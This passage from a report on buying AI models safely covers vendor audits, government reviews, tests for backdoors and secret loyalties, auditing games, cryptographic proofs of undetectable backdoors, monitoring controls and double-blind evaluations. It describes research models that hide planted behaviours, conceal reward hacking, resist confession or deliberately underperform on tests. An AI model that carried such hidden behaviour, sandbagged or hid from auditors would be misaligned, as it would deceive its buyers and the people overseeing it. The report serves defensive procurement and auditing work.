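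The insurer's auditor would need the training logs for the adapter, the access logs for the insurer's files and the lists of datasets used in the vendor's later models. It should choose its own samples, since a vendor that picks them can leave out records that show problems. It also needs to interview the engineers who ran the job, because they know which procedures people skip. Interviews are hard to use if the vendor controls what the auditor can repeat. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which it can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

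How often to repeat the audit depends on how fast things change. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining management and security once or twice a year, reviewing major events such as releases and incidents when they happen, and monitoring the live service automatically. For leading developers, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The insurer could settle for a yearly audit plus a short new one whenever the vendor:

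- changes the base model
- moves the letters to another host
- gives a new subcontractor access to them
- reports an incident
- can't explain a drop in the insurer's weekly test results

The contract should make the old audit conclusions lapse when one of these happens, at least for the part of the system affected.

Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the audited company's board gets the full report and outsiders get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. A buyer should also ask for the scope, the exceptions, the model versions covered and a list of anything the vendor refused to show. If the vendor had no good reason to refuse, the auditor should assume the worst about the missing evidence, as financial auditors sometimes do.

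### Trade secrets and secure access

Vendors have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor who reads a vendor's training methods could later work for a rival, and a stolen copy of the weights may be worth a great deal. The vendor also holds other customers' data, which it may have no right to show anyone.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Both companies had publicly supported editorial independence for evaluators. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Someone with knowledge of past dealings said that the information labs guard most closely can overlap with what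 an evaluator needs to judge risk.

A vendor can protect its secrets and still let an auditor in. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on site or on monitored devices, and splitting the work so that no one person sees everything. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members can read a competitor's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. For the insurer's audit, the vendor could let two named people read the training logs in its office, take notes but no copies, and wait six months before working for a competitor. Auditors lose business while they wait, so a long waiting period would leave buyers with fewer auditors to choose from.

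The auditor can run its tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the vendor can't see the test questions and the auditor can't copy the model's weights. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 it had done so only on small systems outside production. A TEE doesn't help with the parts of an audit that rely on interviews or internal messages.

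Disputes over redactions are harder to settle, because the vendor may have to reveal a secret to show why it should stay secret. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are a reasonable compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. An outside arbitrator would be better, because the vendor wouldn't decide alone what counts as confidential.

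### Governments as evaluators

Government evaluators have no model to sell and may know about threats that private auditors don't. But their reviews are of little use to buyers if the tests stay secret, because buyers can't tell what passing them means. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models and to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

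The secrecy drew criticism. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who called it a "de facto licensing regime", and Representative Lori Trahan, who wants oversight in a civilian agency where people can question it. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The same week, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in the UK that only Washington would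 review leading models.

Relying on the US government's reviews alone would be risky, because the government also buys these models and puts pressure on the companies that make them, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It could delay a favourable review to win a concession in a contract dispute, or go easy on a vendor whose model it needs. The White House's reviews may involve neither, but outsiders cannot check while the criteria are secret.

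Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. Private auditors that depend on vendors for their fees have their own bias, so a buyer is safest with findings from both private and government auditors. If a vendor mentions a government review, the insurer should ask which version of the model the government tested, when, for what and with what result. If the vendor isn't allowed to answer, the insurer should give the review almost no weight.

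## Testing the delivered model for hidden behaviour

An audit examines how the vendor works, and replaying a training run covers only recorded training. The insurer should also test the finished model before accepting it. The insurer's access to the model determines what these tests can find.

| Access | What a tester can do | What this can find | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the answers | Low accuracy, general bias, habits that appear in ordinary use | Behaviour with a rare trigger |
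| White-box | Also read the weights, watch the internal calculations and train the model further | Some fixed triggers, some concealed habits | Triggers that depend on meaning, flaws already in the base model |
| Training data | Read the examples the vendor used | Examples that teach openly harmful behaviour | Harmful examples that look ordinary, and any the vendor left out |

### Ordinary performance tests

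The first test is whether the model sorts letters correctly. The insurer gives the model 1,000 letters that the vendor has never seen and compares its answers with those of the insurer's staff. If the model gets 950 right, its accuracy on similar letters is probably between 93.5% and 96.5%.

A random sample contains few letters of the rarer kinds. If 2% of letters are changes of address, the sample will include about 20 of them, and the model could get half of those wrong while losing only one percentage point of overall accuracy. The insurer should add a couple of hundred letters of each rare kind and score them separately.

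Banerjee and Aarne expect tests like these to catch fairly easily both sabotage that makes a model worse at its job and a political slant in all its answers. Backdoors are harder to catch. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test applications, but the company knows how to get anyone approved by altering the last few digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

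The insurer has the same problem if its model passes every letter containing one odd phrase. If the phrase appears in one in 100,000 ordinary letters, a test on 1,000 letters has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the insurer would probably not notice one extra mistake among the 50 or so it already expects.

Tests in an unrealistic setting are more likely to miss hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that activate only when two signals appear together. One of these signals, such as a particular company's name, never appears in the developer's own tests. The insurer should therefore test the model in the system where it will run, with real names and letterheads.

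### Searching for a trigger

A model that learned a trigger from training examples may have memorised parts of those examples. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on this. It has the model generate text, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and internal calculations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

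The scanner works best on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's main assumption on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have set it off.

Another approach compares the tuned weights with those of the base model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to summarise on one page which words the tuning had affected most, and gave the page to a language model to review. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models when the tuning had changed all the weights, but none when the backdoor was in an adapter, which is what the insurer is buying. Bulut couldn't show that the reviewer did better than a short set of fixed rules. The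 reviewer found more backdoors when it was given the results of a test that ran the model and took little compute.

Comparisons with the base model can also raise false alarms. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a model will learn to recognise a phrase that is common in its tuning data, even without a backdoor. Many of the insurer's letters probably contain the words "without prejudice", so an honestly tuned adapter will react to them more strongly than the base model does. A good detector has to distinguish this reaction from a response to a trigger, so it needs to be tested on clean models that were tuned on the same phrase.

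### Searching for a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty may have no fixed trigger phrase that testers can look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models encouraged harmful action in about 70% of new conversations in which a user with extreme views wanted to help one particular politician, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

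Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with black-box access. They used five "static" methods, which rely on prompts written in advance. In one, they asked the model whom it serves, and in another, they wrote the start of a confession for the model to continue. They tried each method 30 times on each model, at five levels of auditor knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any static method |
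|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus which politician benefits | 17% |
| 5 | All of the above | 33% |

The 17% comes from one method that worked on one model in 5 of 30 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Across all five methods, the rate at level 4 was between 3% and 6% for each model. The zeros are more reliable because they come from 150 attempts per model at each level, but a true rate of 2% could still produce them.

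Running thousands more prompts wouldn't necessarily help, because models under this sort of questioning often produce false claims of loyalty. Lamerton and Roger used another language model to pick out genuine admissions, but a check by hand found that only 71 of its 106 choices were right. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer can't make that check.

Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, couldn't reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones at the first four levels. At level 5, the three trained models showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest untrained model produced loyal-looking answers in 70%.

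Some of these audits probably failed because the loyalty didn't activate. It was unusually narrow, and it appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in conversations similar to its training examples. An attacker with better data might produce a loyalty that activates more often, which would do more harm but could also be easier to find.

Knowing whom to suspect clearly helps, so an auditor could work through a list of suspects. But testing 200 possible beneficiaries under ten possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. The insurer's list is shorter because only certain companies, such as garages, law firms and the vendor itself, would gain from a biased letter sorter. The insurer can take 500 real letters, change only the name of the garage, and compare the model's answers with its answers to the original letters, which serve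 as the control.

### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had much more success with the training data. They mixed harmful conversations into ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Harmful share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
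| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The percentages are precision, the share of flagged conversations that were harmful. They don't show how many harmful conversations the monitor missed. A sample of 100 from the first mix should contain 12 or 13 harmful conversations, so the monitor probably gave the top score to fewer than half of them. That may not matter much, because one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation. The counts are very small, though, and a single different rating would have reduced the last percentage to zero.

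In each mix, the monitor gave the top score to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 400 of the insurer's 20,000 letters, which a few people could read in a day or two. For a base model trained on 10 million documents, it would wrongly flag about 200,000, when the auditor might be looking for only 250 malicious ones.

The harmful conversations in this study were also easy to recognise because they openly encouraged violence, whereas a poisoned example in the insurer's data might be an ordinary letter with the wrong category. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler data could evade monitoring completely, as the number lists in the owl experiment would. The method assumes that the vendor hands over everything it trained on.

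### Auditing games and white-box tools

The best evidence that deep access helps comes from auditing games, in which one group trains a model with a hidden behaviour and others try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored it during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the behaviour (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model, while the other three also had the weights and the training data. The game therefore doesn't show how much the weights would have helped without the data.

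Auditors did worse in another 2025 game, in which the UK AI Security Institute's models deliberately underperformed on tests. None of the ten detection methods, which included some white-box ones, reliably identified these models.

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models to test it on. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to reveal it. The agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right.

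The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. One tool adjusted a model's internal calculations to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the more effective of two kinds of training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on those models. The agent still succeeded 83% of the time with the best black-box tool when models had the same training against confession but had learned their behaviour from documents describing it.

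In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues described a white-box method that did slightly better. They tuned hundreds of copies of a base model, each to have a known habit, then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these copies, made it describe its habit. In their tests on the 56 unfamiliar models, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best black-box tool, so the new method's lead may be very small.

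The adapter found things that other methods had missed. On the UK institute's underperforming models, 33% of the adapter's reports mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't underperform on purpose. It was much weaker on habits already in the base model, which it described correctly 8% and 10% of the time in two tests, compared with 22% and 26% for habits that came from later tuning. *WaXup* (2026) reports that adapters of this kind soon memorise their practice models, and that adding blends of those models to the practice set makes the adapters' reports more accurate.

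Access to the training data helps here too. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a similar adapter using only the suspect model and the dataset it was tuned on. The adapter detected all seven behaviours they had planted and made about half as many false reports as the introspection adapter, which missed some behaviours entirely. The insurer already has its own letters, so it would only need the vendor to run the method or let an auditor run it.

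These success rates don't apply directly to the insurer's model. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the 59% doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model, where every guess would be wrong.

### What no test can find

These methods might improve, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results in 2022 showing that testing cannot detect some backdoors.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that testers with black-box access, who can run the model but not inspect its internals, can't detect. Without the secret key, they can't efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. "Efficiently" means in an amount of time that stays manageable as the problem gets larger. The proof assumes that secure digital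 signatures exist, which most internet security also assumes. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to trigger it.

The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple training methods and for networks with one hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Assuming certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one.

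Bogdanov and colleagues extended this to deep networks in 2026, and removed the word "efficient" from the claim about detection. Their networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a grid of random numbers that shrinks the input, and training never changes it.
- In the remaining layers, a small change going in never causes a very large change coming out, and the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness of pixels.

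The dishonest trainer differs from the honest one only in how it draws the random numbers for the first layer. This gives it a secret pattern that it can add to any input to get a very different input with almost the same output. Nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs, assuming that certain problems about grids of points (lattices) are as hard as cryptographers believe. A tester with unlimited computing power could find some pairs by trying every input, but honestly trained models have such pairs too, so finding one wouldn't prove tampering.

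Bogdanov and colleagues measure how alike the honest and backdoored models are by total variation distance. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

d = ½ × the sum over all outcomes of |P(outcome) − Q(outcome)|

The distance between a fair coin and a loaded one that lands heads 51% of the time is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. Someone who sees one toss and calls the coin loaded if it lands heads will be right about the loaded coin 51% of the time and wrong about the fair one 50% of the time. No rule based on one toss can make those two rates differ by more than 0.01. Similarly, if the distance between honest and backdoored models is 0.01, a test that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones. Many tosses would eventually show which coin it was, but a buyer usually gets only one model.

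For a first layer that turns n numbers into m, the distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this gives 0.1. In the researchers' demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the layer turned 784 numbers into 256, which gives 0.57. If the distance were that large, a test could well work. The researchers left working out the exact distance in such cases to future work.

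### Why this doesn't incriminate language models

The proofs show that someone could plant a backdoor, not that anyone has. The white-box proofs don't cover today's language models, which learn their first layer during training and have a different structure from the networks in the theorems. A pair of inputs with matching outputs is also very different from a model that writes insecure code on command. The black-box result is broader, and it means that an insurer with only API access can't rule out a backdoor by testing the model on more letters.

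Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more positive result for backdoors planted by poisoning the training data, where the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the answers attached to the examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many examples can learn it too.

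Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, neither group did better than chance.

But the defender needs examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a buyer is unlikely to have any before something goes wrong. An automated search for triggers produced good enough examples when the trigger was one or two phrases, but mostly failed when the trigger required ten phrases together. The result also doesn't cover a trainer that controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly, so it is more reassuring about outsiders who post poisoned text online than about a dishonest vendor.

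### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and Shafer, 2024) shows that this is sometimes provably possible. The buyer works out the answer without giving the model the input that might trigger the backdoor. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and the buyer wants the answer for 10. It picks a random number, say 47, and asks the model about 57 (10 + 47) and 47. The model answers 171 and 141, and subtracting gives the correct answer, 30. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and each question looks random, the result will be wrong at most about 2% of the time.

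This works because a known rule links the answers to different questions. One of Goldwasser and Shafer's methods removes every backdoor without needing the weights, but it assumes that the right answers nearly follow a pattern made largely of a few simple waves. Nobody knows of a rule like that for insurance letters, and the category of one letter can't be calculated from the categories of two random ones.

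More practical methods lack such guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, but a trainer who expects the noise can design the backdoor to work despite it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that some backdoors survive further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns against relying on ordinary safety training to remove backdoors, but cites a specialised kind of training that made them easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger in the models tested.

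Checking the training process, where possible, gives stronger assurance than testing the delivered model. The white-box backdoors in these proofs depend on rigged random numbers, so fixing the random seed jointly and replaying the training run would rule them out for that run. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that this suits a buyer that only rents computing power. If the vendor also designs the training method, the buyer has to trust that design too.

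### Limiting what the model can do

The remaining option is to assume that the model might have a backdoor and limit the damage. Banerjee and Aarne call this AI control, which they describe as monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful behaviour. The insurer is in a good position to do this because its model has a narrow job. The surrounding software can reject any output except "claim", "complaint" or "change of address", and the model doesn't need access to the payment system.

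Suppose staff also check a random 5% of the letters that the model passes as valid claims. If a fraudster sends 30 letters with the secret phrase, staff have about a 79% chance of checking at least one. They have only a 5% chance of checking a single letter, so a person should review every large claim regardless of what the model decides. If the insurer uses a second model as a monitor, it should come from a different vendor and a different base model, because a model from the same source might have the same backdoor.

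These limits require staff time, and they suit a letter sorter much better than a coding agent, whose usefulness depends on doing many things. For a model like that, the buyer has to rely more on evidence about how the vendor trained it.

### What a clean report means

The more reliably a test finds backdoors, the more a clean result should reassure the insurer. Nobody knows how many models like this one have a backdoor, but suppose it is 2%. If a search catches 36 out of 41 backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance that this model has one from 2% to about 0.25%. If the search catches only one in ten, the chance is still 1.8%. A test that weak would barely change the insurer's estimate, whatever the starting figure.

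The tester should therefore show that its methods work on models like the insurer's. It could run the same search on 20 adapters for the same base model, some with harmless planted backdoors and some clean, without knowing which are which. If it finds none of the planted backdoors, its clean result for the insurer's adapter is very little evidence that the adapter has no backdoor.

With a good report, the insurer could truthfully tell its regulator that a model with a particular hash sorted 95% of 1,000 unseen letters correctly on a given date. It could also say that the tester found no backdoors using a named search method, and state what share of planted backdoors that method had found in similar models. It could not say that the model has no backdoors, or that the results apply to next month's version. If the tester had only black-box access and no particular beneficiary in mind, the report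 should list secret loyalties as "not tested", even if the tester spent a week asking the model about them.

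## Combining the safeguards in one procurement

A clean test report is evidence of how a model behaves, but not of where the buyer's letters went or whether the service will still run next year. The table compares how the four safeguards support five claims a buyer may want supported. "Prevents" means the breach can't happen while the safeguard works. "Detects" means the buyer has some chance of finding out about the breach, and "compensates" means the buyer can recover money or leave.

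| Claim | Contract | Data segregation | Remote attestation | Audit: the vendor's organisation | Audit: training evidence | Audit: model tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor used the data only as agreed | Compensates | Prevents, for data the vendor never receives | Prevents, if the approved software keeps no copies | Detects | Detects, if the records cover the vendor's other models | Detects, if a model memorised enough |
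| The vendor trained the model as agreed | Compensates | Does nothing | Detects, if training ran in a TEE | Detects | Detects | Detects large shortcuts |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | Compensates | Prevents poisoning by other customers only | Does nothing | Detects weak controls | Detects tampering in recorded training | Detects some kinds |
| Today's model is the one someone checked | Compensates | Does nothing | Prevents, if the buyer withholds data from any other model | Detects | Does nothing | Detects |
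| Service will continue on the agreed terms | Compensates, if the vendor can pay | Does nothing | Does nothing | Detects poor planning | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Only the contract and an audit of the vendor's organisation affect every claim. By itself, the contract can only compensate the buyer, and the audit can only detect problems. Nothing in the table stops a vendor from building in hidden behaviour, so the buyer also has to limit what the model can do. The last row is nearly empty because continuity depends mostly on having a second vendor or a copy of the weights.

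### How the safeguards depend on one another

Most of the "detects" cells in the table hold only if the contract requires the vendor to provide the evidence. An auditor can't replay a training run that the vendor didn't record, and a vendor that doesn't have to provide records has little reason to keep them. Joint random seeds, canaries and attested training all have to be in place before training begins, so a buyer that waits until after signing to ask for evidence has already lost much of it.

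A hash commitment joins the audit to the attestation, because matching hashes show that the model now answering is the one the auditor tested.

Data segregation limits the loss if the other safeguards fail. If the vendor breaks the contract, the auditor misses it and someone defeats the TEE, the damage depends on how much data the vendor holds. At 1,000 letters a day, a vendor that deletes each letter after 30 days holds about 30,000 at a time, while one that never deletes holds 365,000 after a year.

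### The first double-blind evaluation

In August 2026, five organisations announced that they had combined an outside evaluation with attestation on a real proprietary model. They wanted to keep the test questions secret from the vendor. An evaluator who sends questions over an API reveals them, and the vendor may later train on them, even by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but vendors rarely hand over their weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluator puts its questions, and the vendor its weights, into a trusted execution environment (TEE) that neither can look inside.

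Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, supplied safety prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted those prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own evaluation, using private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software each side uses to submit its material and approve the other's. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

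Attestation normally relies on someone reading the code, but here each side's code could contain trade secrets. The design lets a party black out parts of its code if a checking program confirms that those parts call only functions from an agreed list. None of the listed functions can send data out of the TEE, so an evaluator can approve code that it can't fully read. The test runs only after both sides have approved it, and they agree in advance who receives the results.

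The pilot fell short of this design. Gemini's software uses some of Google's own functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or have it all checked against the list, a limitation it knowingly accepted. The source of the TEE's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the system exactly because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

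All three gaps require trust in Google, the company the prompts had to be kept secret from. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google couldn't see them without deliberately subverting its own system. This still protects well against test questions accidentally getting into training data, but less well against a vendor that has decided to cheat.

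Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took that figure from Nvidia's 2023 account of the H100 and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, and a buyer should expect the same.

The participants published the method but no safety score for Gemini. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a news digest from MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and took no payment, although it accepts free API credits from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so the report is largely the participants' account of their own work. The work still goes well beyond OpenMined's 2024 trial, which used an old public model and five rows of public data.

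Before signing a contract, a buyer could use the same method to test a vendor's closed model on the buyer's own confidential files. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a similar service for testing medical models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

Having another company verify the attestation reports would reduce the reliance on Google but not end it. Google Cloud offers Intel's verification service on a different family of machines from the one in the pilot. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), a review that Google commissioned, examined that arrangement and found no major vulnerabilities. It concluded that the arrangement removes the need to trust Google implicitly. But Intel's service compares each report with reference values that Google signs. The review lists the compromise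 of Google's store of those values as a threat, because it could lead Intel's service to accept altered firmware. Adding a second verifier that used the same store wouldn't protect against this.

### Why layers don't simply multiply

Imagine three checks that each miss 20% of bad models. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same model only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now add a shared weakness that defeats all three in 10% of cases. They miss every one of those, and 0.8% of the remaining 90%:

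0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 10.7%

That is 13 times as many misses. A fourth check with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 10.1%. A much worse check, one that misses half of all bad models but doesn't share the weakness, would halve the original figure to 5.4%. A buyer with money for one more check should therefore look for a different kind of evidence before trying to improve on the checks it has.

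*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares two extremes. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, and in one case in ten if they always failed together.

Real checks fall in between, and for one kind there are measurements. Auditors increasingly use AI models to grade other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 language questions, each of which 100 people had also answered. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes. For k judges,

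effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

The problem also appears in legal questions, which are closer to a public agency's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so disagreement between models is a good reason to ask a person, even though agreement is weak evidence that the models are right.

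Using models from different companies somewhat reduces the risk of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more between models with the same developer or base architecture, but also between more accurate models.

The safeguards often share a weakness because they rely on the vendor's own records. If the vendor leaves a dataset off its list, the auditor who samples the list, the program that scans the data and the engineer who replays the run will all miss it. The buyer can look for such weaknesses by writing down what each check relies on and noting any repeated entries.

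### An invented case: the benefits agency

This case and all its figures are invented. A benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a day and wants a model to sort them into "complete", "documents missing" and "needs a specialist". A caseworker will still decide every claim. The agency most fears that the model will wrongly mark some people's claims "documents missing", and that they will wait weeks for money as a result.

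The agency has 206,000 old case files. Before the tender, it removes names, phone numbers and bank details, then sets aside 6,000 files at random. It will use 5,000 of these to test accuracy and 1,000 to test whether the vendor later trained other models on the agency's data. That leaves 200,000 for fine-tuning.

Two bidders reach the final round, and the agency tests both models inside a TEE so that neither vendor sees the questions. Vendor A's flagship model sorts 94% of the files correctly, but it runs across many servers and A offers only a standard SOC 2 report. Vendor B's smaller model sorts 92% correctly and fits on one GPU. B also agrees to attested training and an outside audit. Choosing B means 20 more misrouted claims a day, which will take caseworkers a little over three hours to fix at ten minutes each. The agency decides that the evidence from the attestation and audit justifies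 the extra work, so it chooses B and keeps the test results and both bids on file.

The agency bases the contract on the GSA clause and adds rights to training evidence. B must keep a training record for the agency's adapter and for B's next two base models. As the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, the record must include a manifest giving each dataset's source, version, checksum and preprocessing, and signatures on every saved checkpoint. B refuses to open the records of its existing base model and offers a warranty instead. The agency accepts the warranty and lists the base model in its register of remaining risks.

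Before training, the agency writes 400 pairs of canary files and adds one file from each pair to the data. The added files make up only 0.2% of the data, so a large buyer can run a much more sensitive test than the insurer could. An independent cloud company runs the TEE, and the agency and B choose the random seed together. The agency's key service releases the files only to the approved training program. It also rejects debug versions of the operating system, which let an administrator log in. Pey and colleagues warned that customers could easily leave out that check. After the run, the agency has a signed report with hashes of the base model, the files and the finished adapter.

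The agency includes the canaries even though B never receives readable files, because they don't depend on the chip maker, the cloud company or B's records. They could still reveal misuse if someone had defeated the TEE.

An auditor chosen by the agency then tests the model, which sorts 4,650 of the 5,000 unseen files correctly, or 93%. The auditor's search finds the backdoors in 11 of 15 trial adapters where they were planted, and finds nothing in the agency's adapter. Deliberate underperformance is less of a worry, because *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that training on a single correct example reliably brought out the full ability of models that were hiding it, and the agency has trained on 200,000. The paper also warns that such an improvement doesn't prove a model was hiding its ability, because honest models sometimes improved too.

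The auditor also takes 1,000 files and changes only the claimant's district. The model labels claims from one district "documents missing" six percentage points more often. Caseworkers there used to ask for more paperwork, and the model learned the habit from their files. Nobody tampered with anything, so every hash matches and every training step is correct. The agency removes the district from the files, corrects the labels that reflect the old habit, and has B retrain the adapter.

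The agency wants an audit report that another auditor could assess, so it asks for the six items in *Audit Cards* (2025): the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the resources and access, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the findings. The auditor also lists the hashes of everything that affects the model's answers, and the key service accepts only a model whose hashes match.

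Once the model is in service, staff recheck 50 random claims a day. Over ten working days they should find about 35 ordinary errors. A hidden behaviour affecting 1% of claims would add about five, too few for anyone to notice. The agency therefore also uses data from all the claims to compare, across age groups and types of benefit, how often the model marks a claim as missing documents.

### When to check again

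The scope of each new check should depend on what has changed. Repeating the whole audit after every security patch would delay patches, and the agency would soon stop repeating the audit.

| What changes | What the agency does before relying on the model again |
|---|---|
| Software patch, same weights | The auditor reads the patch and signs the new software hash; staff run 1,000 test files |
| Instructions or filters | Repeats the accuracy and group tests |
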